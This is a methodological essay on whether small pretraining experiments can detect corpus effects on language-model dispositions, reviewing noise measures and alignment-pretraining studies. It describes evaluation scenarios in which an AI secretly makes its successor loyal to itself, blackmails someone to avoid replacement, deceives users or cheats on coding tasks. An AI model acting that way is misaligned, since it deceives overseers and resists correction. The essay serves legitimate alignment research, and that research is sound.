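# Can small pretraining experiments measure a language model's dispositions above the noise?

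## What is a disposition, and how is it measured in a small base model?

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Pretraining starts with random parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and changes them step by step so that the model gets better at predicting the text in a very large collection, the corpus. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Developers train it to answer questions, refuse requests and speak as an assistant only later, in post-training.

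The choice of corpus has a large effect on the base model. Training a full-size model on every candidate corpus would cost too much, so developers train small models on each and test those. Nearly all the tests concern knowledge and reasoning. It is much less clear whether developers can also use small models to measure how a corpus changes what a model tends to say or do, such as how often it finishes a sentence with an insult or gives a deceptive action a higher probability than an honest one. Corpora may well differ in their effects on these tendencies, but scores also vary by chance, and with small models and short tests this variation may be as large as the differences between corpora.

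### Comparing corpora with small models

In a pretraining ablation, researchers fix the training recipe (the architecture, the number of parameters and the number of tokens), change only the data, and compare the scores. *Dolma* (2024), which documents an open corpus of three trillion tokens, compares a baseline dataset with one that has undergone an "intervention", such as a new filter. *Dolma* used models of 1.2 billion parameters and stopped each run at 150 billion tokens to save money.

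The company Hugging Face built FineWeb, a 15-trillion-token corpus drawn from public web crawls, through a long series of such comparisons. The "small" test models had 1.71 billion parameters, according to *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024), though an earlier web report on the same work, Hugging Face's *FineWeb*, gives 1.82 billion. To test a filter, the researchers trained each model on about 28 billion tokens, roughly the amount recommended for that size by the "Chinchilla" rule, a guide to splitting a computing budget between model size and text. They used 350 billion tokens for some tests of deduplication (removing repeated documents) and for runs confirming that the gains added up.

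They also trained two models for every version of the data and compared the averages. The two models used different random subsets of the corpus and different seeds. A seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a training run, such as the initial weights and the order of the data. In total they trained over 70 models, which took an estimated 80,000 hours on H100 chips.

Other projects use smaller models. DCLM, a public testbed in which participants filter a training set out of 240 trillion tokens of web text, covers sizes from about 400 million to about 7 billion parameters, and even the smallest models give some signal about which training sets are better. The ablations in *RedPajama* (2024), on another open web corpus, used models with 468 million parameters. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) covers the widest range, with 1,050 models spanning 25 corpora, 14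 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and three seeds for each combination. The models were trained on 100 tokens per parameter, so the largest were trained on about 100 billion tokens.

A small model fails most hard tests, and a test that every model fails cannot separate one corpus from another. The RedPajama team ran into this at 468 million parameters and had to look for benchmarks, that is, standard sets of test questions, that still gave a usable signal. Penedo and colleagues had already set out criteria for the purpose. They kept a benchmark if:

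- scores varied little between runs on different random samples of the same dataset;
- scores rose steadily, or nearly so, over the course of training;
- models of this size scored above random guessing.

Eight benchmarks passed, including HellaSwag, where the task is to pick the sensible ending for a short description, and MMLU, a collection of exam questions. The team cut the long benchmarks to 1,000 items each. TII's *NeurIPS 2025 E2LMC*, which announces a competition on testing models early in training, also describes smooth, informative HellaSwag curves for a 500-million-parameter model, while tests of mathematics and code remain hard to use at that stage.

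Even on benchmarks selected in this way, the gaps are narrow. When Penedo and colleagues tried sixteen filters, the average scores all fell between 42.03% and 42.93%. A much stronger intervention, keeping only pages that a classifier rated as educational, raised the MMLU score from 33% to 37% after 350 billion training tokens, where guessing would score 25%.

These benchmarks measure academic ability, which Penedo and colleagues list among the limits of their work. They did look for social bias, but in the text of the corpus, where, for example, words for religions often occurred next to words about dating. A result closer to behaviour is that the model trained on FineWeb generally predicted text from 4chan, Gab and the "manosphere" better than the model trained on the educational subset. The choice of corpus therefore affects how well a small model predicts hostile text, but this result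 does not measure how often the model would produce such text after an ordinary prompt.

### Capability and disposition

A disposition is what a model tends to do or say when several responses are open to it, whereas a capability is something it can do. Many researchers call dispositions "propensities", and *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) distinguishes them from capabilities in nearly the same words. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires providers to look for risks in a model's propensities, such as a tendency to hallucinate, as well as in its capabilities. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) argues that evaluation has concentrated on capabilities, although other factors also help explain and predict behaviour.

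The difference affects measurement at the level of the item, meaning a single test question or scenario. A capability item has a correct answer. If it offers four options, a model that guesses at random will be right about a quarter of the time, so accuracy reliably above that is evidence of ability.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on corpora with different amounts of text about AI systems. One test item puts the model in charge of designing its own successor. The model can make the successor faithful to the developers' goals, or make it loyal to the present model's goals and hide this from evaluators. The researchers label the second action misaligned. That label records which action people would object to, and a model can choose either one without making a factual mistake. Personality questions go further because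 they have no right answer. Tice and colleagues also used TRAIT, a personality test whose items offer four responses, two that express a high level of a trait such as extraversion and two that express a low level.

A misalignment rate (the share of scenarios in which the model prefers the misaligned action) of 50% is also hard to interpret. It is the rate that random choice between two actions would give, but it has several possible causes. The model may be unable to follow the scenarios. It may always pick the first option, when the misaligned action comes first in half of them. Or it may have a firm preference in every scenario, for the misaligned action in half and for the other action in the rest. Only the last of these is the kind of disposition the test is meant to measure, and the overall rate doesn't distinguish between them. A researcher would have to reword the items or swap the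 options and check whether the model still prefers the same action in each scenario.

This makes it hard to borrow the FineWeb criteria. Low variation between runs is just as desirable in a disposition test, but scoring above random guessing has no clear counterpart, since rates of 30% and 70% are equally far from 50% and equally informative. Steady improvement over training also has no clear counterpart, because a misalignment rate might rise, fall, or rise and then fall as the model learns, and none of these patterns would show that the test was broken.

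Researchers usually model the probability of success on a capability test with a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that always rises with ability and crosses one half where ability matches the item's difficulty. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* uses a "bilogistic" generalisation for propensities, which replaces the item's single difficulty with an interval that has a lower and an upper bound. For example, an agent can fail a task that calls for some caution by being either reckless or timid. To place a model on the scale, the researcher shifts it from −3 to +3 with system prompts (standing instructions given before the conversation) and scores the responses against the intervals. This method probably suits assistants better than base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions.

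A base model will continue a villain's speech as readily as a saint's, so it is unclear in what sense it has dispositions at all. Tice and colleagues address this with what they call an alignment prior, which is the distribution over aligned and misaligned behaviours that a base model draws from when the prompt sets up a particular persona. Their prompts set up an AI assistant, and the score measures how the model predicts that such an assistant will act. The disposition is therefore a property of the model and a type of prompt together. This is good enough for comparing corpora, provided that every model gets the same prompts.

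### Three ways to read a disposition

One way to measure a disposition is to sample the model's continuations of an opening and run a classifier over them. For example, if the model writes 20 continuations of "The new neighbours turned out to be" and a toxicity classifier flags three, the rate for that opening is 15%. Of the methods, this is the closest to what a user would see, and the model only has to continue text. However, sampling adds its own randomness, the classifier makes errors, and toxic continuations may be so rare that most samples contain no information about the difference between two corpora.

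One way to measure a disposition is to compare the probabilities a model gives to two actions, without having it generate any text. The researcher appends each action to the scenario and records the probability of those exact words. Suppose the scenario is about an accounting error, and the model gives "tell the manager about it" a probability of 2⁻³⁰ and "say nothing" a probability of 2⁻²². "Say nothing" is then 256 times as likely, but it is also shorter, and longer strings nearly always get lower probabilities because each extra token multiplies the probability by another number below one.

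A common correction divides the negative log probability of each answer by its length. The first answer has 30 bits over 25 characters, or 1.2 bits per character, and the second has 22 bits over 11 characters, or 2.0. (These are also bits per byte, since a character of plain English text takes one byte.) A lower score means the answer is more probable per character, so telling the manager now scores as the preferred action. The scoring rule alone reversed the result, since the model's probabilities did not change. Researchers therefore have to fix the rule before they look at the results, and preferably write the two actions at similar length.

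When Magnusson and colleagues used small models to predict which corpus would perform better at 1 billion parameters, continuous measures based on the likelihood of the answers did at least as well as counting correct answers. This is evidence that probability-based scores suit small models, but it may not carry over to dispositions. On five of their ten benchmarks, the measures that helped most at small sizes were raw likelihoods, which ignore how probable the wrong answers are relative to the right one. A disposition test needs that comparison, because a model that becomes more fluent will give higher probability to both the honest action and the dishonest one, and only their relative probability reflects its tendencies.

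The researcher can have the model answer with a letter. The prompt lists the two actions as A and B and ends with "Answer:", and the researcher compares the probabilities of the two letters as the next token. If A gets 0.31 and B gets 0.24, the model's choice is A, with 56% of the probability that falls on either letter. The length of each action's wording no longer matters, and each item needs only one pass through the model. However, the model must connect each letter to the action beside it, and a small base model may have seen too few multiple-choice questions to do this. The probabilities may then reflect a preference for one of the letters, or for whichever option comes first, rather than for an action.

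To guard against this, Tice and colleagues included a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions in midtraining, a shorter late stage of base-model training on selected data, so that their models would be familiar with the format. They also presented each scenario with the options in both orders. Without these steps, testing an off-the-shelf base model of 400 million parameters with lettered options may measure how well it handles multiple choice instead of its dispositions.

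### One gap, three possible accidents

In a hypothetical experiment, a researcher trains one 400-million-parameter model on corpus A and another on corpus B, then tests both on the same 500 two-action scenarios, each in one fixed wording. The model trained on corpus A prefers the misaligned action in 225 scenarios (45%) and the model trained on corpus B in 205 (41%), a difference of 20 scenarios. The corpora may have caused this difference, but it could also arise if they had no effect.

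The seed is one possible cause. A model trained on corpus A with different initial weights and a different data order might have scored 42%. Seed noise is the spread in a score among runs that differ only in their seeds. Magnusson and colleagues found that on most of their capability benchmarks, the standard deviation between runs of 1-billion-parameter models could reach 2 percentage points for some corpora. If a misalignment rate varied as much, the difference between two runs on the *same* corpus would have a standard deviation of about 2.8 points (2 × √2). A gap of 4 points or more would then occur in roughly one in six such comparisons.

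The prompt's wording may also affect the gap. Prompt noise is the spread in a score when the same question is worded, formatted or ordered differently. Hugging Face remarks that pretrained models are much more sensitive to prompt details than instruction-tuned models, so the problem is likely to be worse in base models. It affects the comparison only if the two models respond differently to the change. Replacing "Answer:" with "Response:" leaves the gap unchanged if it raises both scores by six points, but erases or reverses the gap if it raises only the score for corpus B.

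The choice of scenarios is another source of error. The researcher could have written many other scenarios on the same themes, and a different set of 500 would have given somewhat different rates. This is called item sampling error. For a single score of 45% on 500 independent items, the standard error is about 2.2 points. Because both models face the same scenarios, part of this error cancels out of the gap between their scores. How much cancels depends on how often the two models agree.

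More scenarios reduce item sampling error and more wordings reduce prompt noise, but only more training runs with new seeds reduce seed noise. Tice and colleagues had 4,174 questions and eight prompt formats, but they could not afford repeat runs because one run took about 20,000 H100 hours. Their error bars therefore show only variation across prompts. Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters multiplied by tokens, so a model with 400 million parameters trained on 40 billion tokens needs less than a two-hundredth of the compute of one of those runs, and a modest budget could cover several seeds.

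## How much can pretraining data change a model's dispositions?

The number of seeds a small experiment needs depends on how large a difference it has to detect. The best evidence on the size of that difference comes from Tice and colleagues, who trained models from scratch on corpora that differed mainly in their content about AI. They wanted to know whether writing about dangerous AI systems, from science fiction to technical research on AI safety, makes a model more likely to predict that an AI assistant will behave badly. They call this self-fulfilling misalignment.

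### Four versions of one corpus

The four main models each have 6.9 billion parameters and were trained on about 500 billion tokens of DCLM web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining. The baseline corpus was unfiltered, so it contained as much discussion of AI as the original web text.

For the filtered corpus, the researchers removed every document that matched a keyword list. A document matched if it contained a term such as "Skynet" or "large language models", or a combination of terms such as "robot" and "kills". The list flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data, which the researchers replaced by repeating documents that had passed the filter. They preferred removing too much to removing too little, so the filter also removed a good deal of ordinary writing about software, biology and military affairs.

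The other two corpora were unfiltered but had synthetic documents added, at about 1% of all tokens. Language models wrote these documents in the style of news articles, research papers, lecture transcripts and film summaries. In each document, an AI faces a high-stakes decision. It takes the misaligned action in one corpus and the aligned action in the other. The documents also explain why the AI avoided the alternative.

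Claude Opus 4.5, a commercial assistant model, wrote the test's 4,174 two-action scenarios. It based 2,671 of them on blog posts, essays and podcast transcripts about AI safety (the article questions) and 1,503 on a textbook (the textbook questions). The researchers then generated synthetic documents for the article questions only, averaging about 2,800 of each kind per question. A model trained on these documents has therefore been trained on many accounts of an AI in nearly the same situations as those in the article questions. The textbook questions test whether the effect spreads to other scenarios, although the topics overlap and the same model wrote both sets.

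The researchers averaged the results over the eight prompt formats, which combined four layouts with both orders of the options. To check the labels, they gave the questions to GPT-5.2, a much stronger model. It chose the misaligned action less than 1% of the time when told to be helpful, harmless and honest, and 99% of the time when told to answer as a misaligned AI would. A capable model can evidently tell the two actions apart, but a small base model may not be able to.

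### Large effects and small ones

These are the misalignment rates of the four base models:

| Corpus | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% |
| Misalignment documents added | 51% | 40% |
| Alignment documents added | 9% | 6% |

The alignment documents had by far the largest effect. The 36-point fall on the article questions is equivalent to the model switching from the misaligned action to the aligned one in about 950 of the 2,671 scenarios. The fall on the textbook questions was nearly as large, at 34 points, so the model had learned more than the right answers to particular scenarios.

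However, the documents probably worked so well because they resembled the test. Tice and colleagues also tried midtraining on fiction with admirable AI characters, including public-domain novels such as *Huckleberry Finn* rewritten to give the hero a steadfast AI companion. The fiction lowered misalignment much less than the documents built around the test scenarios. The researchers suggest that the documents' similarity to the test may be the main reason for this difference, though they note that many of the tokens in stories go to plot and scenery.

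Filtering lowered the rate by 14 points on the article questions and 18 on the textbook questions. This comparison is the closest to an ordinary pretraining ablation, because nobody wrote any of the text with the test in mind. It is still an extreme case, because two ordinary web corpora would both contain plenty of writing about AI, and the gap between them would probably be smaller.

It is also uncertain how much of the gap is due to disposition. Ignorance about AI doesn't explain the filtered model's lower rate, since guessing would have moved the rate towards 50%, and it moved away. But the unfiltered model had the strongest position bias, a tendency to choose an option because of where it appears, which also pulls a rate towards 50%. Part of the unfiltered model's 45% may come from this bias.

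Including the misalignment documents throughout training had a small effect. The rate rose by 6 points on the article questions and from 39.6% to 40.1% on the textbook questions. Across the eight prompt variants, the standard error was about 2 points for the unfiltered model and 1 point for the model with misalignment documents. If these errors are independent, the 6-point gap is nearly three times its standard error, so it is probably more than variation between prompts.

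The figure may also depend on when the researchers measured it. During the first 2,000 steps of midtraining (about 8.4 billion tokens), this model's misalignment rate fell substantially, even though the share of misalignment documents in its training data stayed the same. Tice and colleagues could not explain the fall and found no obvious mistake in their setup.

Timing made a large difference in other runs too. When the researchers added misalignment documents only during midtraining, the rates reached 67% on article questions and 60% on textbook questions. When they instead trained the finished baseline model on another billion tokens, half of them from misalignment documents, the rates reached 74% and 68%. These late additions used about 500 million synthetic tokens, compared with 5.5 billion for the model that saw such documents throughout. Adding alignment documents at the very end brought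 both rates down to about 1%.

Adding targeted text late in training produces a bigger effect from fewer tokens, which is encouraging for anyone with a small budget. But this kind of experiment only measures how a base model responds to a concentrated dose of new text, while most pretraining ablations compare whole corpora whose differences are spread across the run.

The effects also varied by trait. On TRAIT, the model trained with alignment documents scored lower on Machiavellianism and psychopathy than the unfiltered model, but the four models differed little on extraversion, agreeableness and the other Big Five traits. A corpus can therefore substantially change a model's answers about deception and power-seeking with little effect on its general personality scores.

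### One run for each corpus

Tice and colleagues trained only one model per condition, so their error bars reflect variation across prompts but not across seeds. At the rental price they assume, each run cost roughly $35,000, and a second seed for all four conditions would have cost about $140,000. To address this limitation, they cite other work that found training surprisingly stable across seeds, and note that they checked several prompts and several points during midtraining. They did not measure how stable the misalignment rate itself was across seeds.

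For the 36-point gap to be only two standard deviations of the difference between two runs, single-run scores would need a standard deviation across seeds of about 13 points. That figure falls to 5 points for the 14-point gap and about 2 points for the 6-point gap. Seed noise of 2 points, as seen on some capability benchmarks, could plausibly explain the 6-point gap but is very unlikely to explain the 36-point one.

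The capability scores are a reason to be cautious about the middle of this range. After post-training, the model with alignment documents scored 74% on ARC Easy (school science questions) and 55% on PIQA (questions about everyday physical tasks), compared with 85% and 66% for the unfiltered model. When the researchers added alignment documents to the filtered corpus instead, the scores were 84% and 66%, almost the same as the unfiltered model's. If the documents had harmed performance, we would expect a drop in both cases. Tice and colleagues say a different data order may have caused some of the fluctuation, which would mean that scores can swing by 11 points largely by chance. These are capability tests on post-trained models, so the figure doesn't carry over directly to misalignment rates in base models, but it makes the 14-point effect of filtering look less certain than its error bars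 suggest.

The late-addition models are less exposed to this problem. Those in the unfiltered series started from the same pretrained checkpoint as the baseline, so different initial weights or a different order for the first 500 billion tokens cannot explain their scores, though chance variation in the later stages still could.

### The order changed after post-training

The researchers then gave all four models the same post-training, with about 2.15 million example conversations followed by some 270,000 pairs of better and worse responses. On the article questions, with no instruction about what kind of assistant to be, the misalignment rates were:

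- 35% for the unfiltered model;
- 31% for the filtered model;
- 27% for the model with misalignment documents;
- 13% for the model with alignment documents.

The model trained with misalignment documents was the worst of the four base models but the second best after post-training. It was 6 points worse than the unfiltered model before post-training and 8 points better afterwards. When prompted to be a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, it was 13 points better.

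Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to target in post-training, as other researchers have argued about toxic text. This might be right, but only for early exposure, because the models that received misalignment documents late in training still had rates of 45% and 46% after post-training, well above the unfiltered model's. Chance is another possible explanation, since each of these results also comes from one run.

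The other two main comparisons kept their direction. Filtering still lowered the rate, though by 4 points instead of 14, and adding alignment documents still lowered it the most. A ranking of base models may therefore predict the ranking of the finished assistants when the differences are large, but not when they are small.

### The same documents in a larger model

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) tested the published documents from the same project on a much more capable model, similar in size to the reasoning model o4-mini. After standard pretraining, one copy of the model was trained on 230,000 alignment documents (about 340 million tokens), another on the same number of misalignment documents, and a third on neither. All three then went through reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning problems, but no safety training, which might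 have hidden the documents' effect.

On both the article and textbook questions, the model trained with alignment documents did best, as expected, followed by the one with no extra documents and then the one with misalignment documents. The differences were smaller than those Tice and colleagues found, and they were smaller on the textbook questions than on the article questions. All three models also chose the aligned action much more often than the 6.9-billion-parameter models had, which left less room for differences.

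The pattern did not hold on tests that were less like the documents. OpenAI ran seven tests in a chat setting, including tests of deception in conversations drawn from real ChatGPT use and of willingness to blackmail someone to avoid being replaced. The model trained on alignment documents and the one trained on misalignment documents scored about the same on five of the seven. The alignment model did better on blackmail, and the misalignment model did better on a test of concern for human well-being. Both did at least as well as the model with no extra documents on all seven tests.

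The three models did not differ significantly in their average scores on tests where they acted as agents, including coding tasks that were impossible to pass without cheating.

OpenAI suggests that both kinds of document may have made alignment more prominent to the model, whichever action the fictional AI took. If so, an experiment that compares only alignment documents with misalignment documents could find no difference even though both had changed the model. Detecting the change would require a third corpus with neither kind of document. The evidence for this explanation is limited, since there was again only one midtraining run per condition, and the researchers note that 340 million tokens may have been too few.

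### How easily the effects disappear

In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) studied a much narrower disposition, the tendency to consider animal welfare when giving advice. They tested Llama 3.1, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on 26 questions, such as how a city might move a colony of foxes out of a park. They asked each question 30 times and had another language model grade the answers.

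A model trained on about 3,000 synthetic documents scored 77%, compared with 40% for a model trained on pro-animal questions and answers. Part of that gap may be due to quantity, because the documents contained about 27 times as many relevant tokens. When the researchers trained both models on unrelated instructions, the gap shrank to 6 points after 2,500 examples and to less than 1 point after 5,000.

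A better control in the same study was a model trained on documents about urban density, made with the same process. After 5,000 unrelated examples, the model trained on animal documents still scored higher than this control (56% against 45%). The control matters because the score evidently depends partly on being able to answer questions at all. General instruction training with almost no animal welfare content raised the original base model's score from 10% to between 17% and 20%.

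Asking each question 30 times gave a standard error of only about 0.3 points, but this measures variation in the model's answers and does not include variation from using a different set of 26 questions or training the model again. Brazilek and Tidmarsh compared documents written by three different language models and found a gap of about 9 points between the best and worst, with a p-value of 0.0002. They trained only one model on each set of documents, so random variation between training runs could still have produced the gap.

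Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, found a very large effect that was easy to remove. They invented a trading world in which an AI assigns crews to voyages, and trained models with up to 110 billion parameters on documents describing either a charter of fair allocation or the pursuit of profit. The models then learned the task from 8,192 examples in which both principles gave the same answer. When the principles conflicted, the largest model followed the charter 90% of the time after training on the charter documents. Replacing 164 of the examples with ones that favoured profit cut this to 13%.

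A model with 4 billion parameters showed no effect from the documents at any dose the researchers tried, up to 50 million tokens. They tested it only after further training on the task, so a base model of that size might still show an effect. Even so, given this result, the 36-point effect doesn't justify assuming that a model with 400 million parameters will show something similar.

Most of the conditions in this study also had only one seed, but repeat runs are possible at this stage of training. Anthropic reported error bars over four training seeds in a midtraining experiment. The models in that experiment learned different values from identical fine-tuning data about cheese preferences, depending on which documents they had been trained on beforehand.

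### Effects by size

The table lists the main measured effects from largest to smallest. The last column gives the standard deviation between single runs at which the gap would equal two standard deviations of the difference between two runs. The results from Tice and colleagues are for base models, before post-training.

| Study | Change in training data | Test | Scores | Gap in points | Seed noise that could hide it |
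|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazilek and Tidmarsh | Animal documents instead of questions and answers | Animal welfare | 40% → 77% | 36 | 13 |
| Tice and colleagues | Alignment documents throughout | Article questions | 45% → 9% | 36 | 13 |
| Tice and colleagues | Alignment documents throughout | Textbook questions | 40% → 6% | 34 | 12 |
| Tice and colleagues | Misalignment documents at the very end | Article questions | 45% → 74% | 29 | 10 |
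| Tice and colleagues | Misalignment documents at the very end | Textbook questions | 40% → 68% | 28 | 10 |
| Tice and colleagues | AI-related text filtered out | Textbook questions | 40% → 22% | 18 | 6 |
| Tice and colleagues | AI-related text filtered out | Article questions | 45% → 31% | 14 | 5 |
| Brazilek and Tidmarsh | Animal documents instead of urban density documents, then 5,000 unrelated examples | Animal welfare | 45% → 56% | 11 | 4 |
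| Tice and colleagues | Misalignment documents throughout | Article questions | 45% → 51% | 6 | 2 |
| Tice and colleagues | Misalignment documents throughout | Textbook questions | 40% → 40% | Under 1 | 0.2 |

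## How is a difference between datasets compared with noise?

A 14-point gap between two corpora is strong evidence of a real difference if chance moves each score by one point, but weak evidence if chance moves each score by ten. Developers face the same problem when they compare corpora on capability benchmarks. Magnusson and colleagues measured how often small models rank corpora in the same order as larger models. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, looked for a way to tell, using little compute, which benchmarks are likely to produce the same ranking in small and larger models.

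### How often small models rank corpora correctly

The 25 corpora in DataDecide include well-known web datasets such as C4, Dolma and DCLM, as well as variants such as Dolma without its code or its Reddit posts, DCLM after a stricter quality filter, and mixtures of Dolma and DCLM. For each corpus, Magnusson and colleagues trained three 1-billion-parameter models to completion with different seeds and averaged their scores. They treated the ranking of these averages as the right answer and checked how well smaller models reproduced it.

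Their measure, decision accuracy, is the share of pairs of corpora that the small models put in the same order as the large ones:

decision accuracy = pairs in the same order at both sizes ÷ all pairs

Twenty-five corpora form 300 pairs, so guessing would order about 150 correctly. The researchers ordered about 240 pairs (80%) correctly by averaging ten benchmarks on models with 150 million parameters. Training a model of that size takes about 2% of the compute used for the larger model, because it has fewer parameters and fewer training tokens. Every pair has equal weight, so swapping two nearly identical corpora counts as much as swapping the best with the worst. Some of the 60 errors probably concern pairs where the choice hardly matters.

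Small models could predict the ranking on ARC Easy with about a hundred-thousandth of the compute, while HellaSwag needed far more. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, predictions were no better than guessing until the researchers used partly trained versions of the 1-billion-parameter models. They also tried eight ways of extrapolating from several small sizes, and none gave better decisions for the same compute than ranking the models at one size.

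A small model might rank two corpora in the wrong order for at least two reasons. Chance may have reversed the order, or the order may really change with size, so that one corpus is better for small models and the other for large ones. More seeds would fix only the first problem. Magnusson and colleagues often saw the trends for different corpora cross, but found it difficult to tell real crossings from noise.

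### The signal-to-noise ratio

Magnusson and colleagues noticed that a benchmark tends to be useful for choosing between corpora when its scores differ widely between corpora and little between repeat runs. MMLU did well mainly because its scores were stable across repeat runs, and ARC Easy mainly because its scores differed widely between corpora. Heineman and colleagues expressed this idea as a formula.

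Their signal is the difference between the highest and lowest scores, divided by the average score of all the models:

signal = max |mⱼ − mₖ| ÷ m̄

Here each m is the final score of a model trained on one corpus, m̄ is the average of these scores, and j and k run over every pair of models.

For noise they used checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save during training. Scores go up and down from one checkpoint to the next even when the model has almost stopped improving. For example, the accuracy of one 1-billion-parameter model on ARC Challenge, a harder set of science questions, ranged over 1.7 points within its last 30 checkpoints. If c₁ to cₙ are the scores of a model's last n checkpoints and c̄ is their average, then:

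noise = √[Σ(cᵢ − c̄)² ÷ (n − 1)] ÷ c̄

This is the standard deviation as a fraction of the average score. The researchers divided both quantities by an average so that they could compare benchmarks with different units. The signal-to-noise ratio is then:

signal-to-noise ratio = signal ÷ noise

For the DataDecide models, the noise of each model was calculated from its last five checkpoints, and the results were averaged over the 25 corpora. Using checkpoints requires no extra training. The method was justified with 20 additional runs, in which noise between checkpoints correlated with noise between seeds.

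Both signal and noise matter. In one comparison, MMLU and CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, had almost the same signal, 0.054 and 0.056. But the noise was 0.004 on MMLU and 0.01 on CommonsenseQA, so the signal-to-noise ratios were about 13.5 and 5.6. When the researchers repeatedly drew different checkpoints from the end of training and recalculated decision accuracy, the results varied less on MMLU.

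To test the ratio, they used DataDecide models with 60 million to 750 million parameters to predict the ranking at 1 billion. Neither signal nor noise alone correlated with decision accuracy, but a linear fit to their ratio accounted for about 63% of the variation in it (R² = 0.626). This is a strong result for such a simple measure, but all the benchmarks shared the same corpora and models, so it is weaker evidence than the same correlation across independent experiments would be.

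Errors that affect every checkpoint in the same way do not show up in the ratio. One such error comes from the learning rate, which sets how far each training step changes the parameters. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) compared rankings of corpora from three small architectures, with about 70 million to 125 million parameters, against those from larger models. At standard learning rates the rank correlation was below 0.75, where 1 means identical rankings. At much lower rates it was above 0.92. A small experiment could therefore have very stable scores and still rank the corpora wrongly because of its learning rate.

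The ratio also depends on model size. On SocialIQA, a test of reasoning about social situations, it was 8.7 among models of roughly 1.5 billion parameters but only 2.0 at 32 billion, where the models' scores were much closer together. On a hard mathematics test, it rose from 0.9 at 1.5 billion to 4.5 at 7 billion. For those sizes, Heineman and colleagues had to take the signal from publicly available models, which differ in more than their data. Still, the ratio should also depend on model size for tests of dispositions, so a good ratio at 7 billion parameters doesn't show that the same test will work at 400 million.

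### Three ways to raise the ratio

Replacing accuracy with the bits-per-byte of the correct answer helped most. A lower score means the model gives that answer a higher probability. Bits-per-byte changes with even small shifts in probability, while accuracy changes only when the model's preferred answer does. With this change, decision accuracy from 150 million to 1 billion parameters improved on 90% of the benchmarks. The table shows some of the best and worst cases, including GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

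| Benchmark | Ratio with accuracy | Ratio with bits-per-byte | Decision accuracy with accuracy | Decision accuracy with bits-per-byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SocialIQA | 5.5 | 48.0 | 55% | 80% |
| HellaSwag | 11.8 | 14.9 | 74% | 95% |
| GSM8K | 1.2 | 7.0 | 46% | 77% |
| BoolQ | 1.5 | 64.8 | 48% | 62% |
| PIQA | 4.2 | 8.8 | 73% | 73% |
| CommonsenseQA | 5.5 | 41.9 | 69% | 66% |

A higher ratio usually improves decision accuracy, but not always. On PIQA the ratio doubled but decision accuracy barely changed, and on CommonsenseQA the ratio rose more than sevenfold while decision accuracy fell slightly.

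The formula for decision accuracy applies the same score to small and large models, so the 80% for SocialIQA means that bits-per-byte in small models predicted bits-per-byte in large ones, not which corpus would lead to more correct answers. Magnusson and colleagues found that, on two mathematics benchmarks, a similar likelihood score in small models was little better than guessing at predicting large models' accuracy, but predicted the same likelihood score in large models correctly more than 80% of the time.

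A disposition test has no correct answer, so a researcher would have to score the difference in bits-per-byte between the aligned and the misaligned action. That difference might well have a lower signal-to-noise ratio than the bits-per-byte of either action alone.

Averaging checkpoints is simpler and works with any kind of score. Heineman and colleagues averaged the last few checkpoints at both model sizes, which raised decision accuracy from 60 million to 1 billion parameters from 68.9% to 71.3% on the average of all 30 benchmarks, measured in bits-per-byte. On most individual benchmarks, decision accuracy changed by less than a point, and on some it fell slightly. With the benchmarks' usual scores, such as accuracy, it rose much more on the 30-benchmark average, from 62% to 77%. This larger gain is relevant to misalignment rates, which also count discrete choices. But all the checkpoints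 in a run share the same initial weights and data order, so averaging them can't remove the part of seed noise that lasts until the end of training.

The researchers also tried dropping noisy subtasks. They calculated the ratio for each subject in MMLU and added subjects one by one, starting with the highest ratio. The best 16 subjects gave a higher ratio than the full set of 57 and raised decision accuracy by 2.6 points. On AutoBencher, a test that a language model had written from Wikipedia articles, the best six subtasks raised decision accuracy by 5 points. Poor questions may partly explain why some subtasks have low ratios. Other researchers had found errors in at least 5% of the questions in 20 MMLU subjects, and ten of those subjects were among the 20 with the lowest ratios.

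A longer test is therefore not always better. Benchmarks generally improved as they grew to about 1,000 questions, but some gained little after that. A random sample of 1,000 questions from ARC Easy led to better decisions than all of MMLU, which has more than ten times as many questions.

For dispositions, I would be more careful about dropping subtasks, if "misalignment" is meant to cover deception, power-seeking and resistance to shutdown.

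If the questions about deception were the noisiest, removing them would raise the ratio, but the test would no longer cover deception. Some subtasks will also have a high ratio by luck, so a researcher who selects subtasks using one set of corpora should check them on another.

### Reversing the score changes the ratio

The formula has a further problem when the score is a misalignment rate. The four base models that Tice and colleagues trained chose the misaligned action in 9%, 31%, 45% and 51% of the article questions. Suppose that each score has a standard deviation of 2 points. This is an assumption, since each model had only one run. The researcher could equally well count aligned choices, which would make the scores 91%, 69%, 55% and 49%. The models' answers are exactly the same, but the ratio is not:

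| | Counting misaligned choices | Counting aligned choices |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 34 | 66 |
| Largest difference | 42 | 42 |
| Signal | 42 ÷ 34 = 1.24 | 42 ÷ 66 = 0.64 |
| Noise of each model | 0.222, 0.065, 0.044, 0.039 | 0.022, 0.029, 0.036, 0.041 |
| Average noise | 0.093 | 0.032 |
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 13 | 20 |

The two divisions don't cancel because the formula divides the largest difference by the average of all four scores, but divides each model's noise by that model's own score. Two points of noise is about 22% of a score of 9 and about 2% of a score of 91, so the model with alignment documents contributes far more noise when the researcher counts misaligned choices rather than aligned ones.

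When every model has the same noise in points, the formula simplifies to:

ratio = (largest difference ÷ noise in points) × (harmonic mean ÷ ordinary mean)

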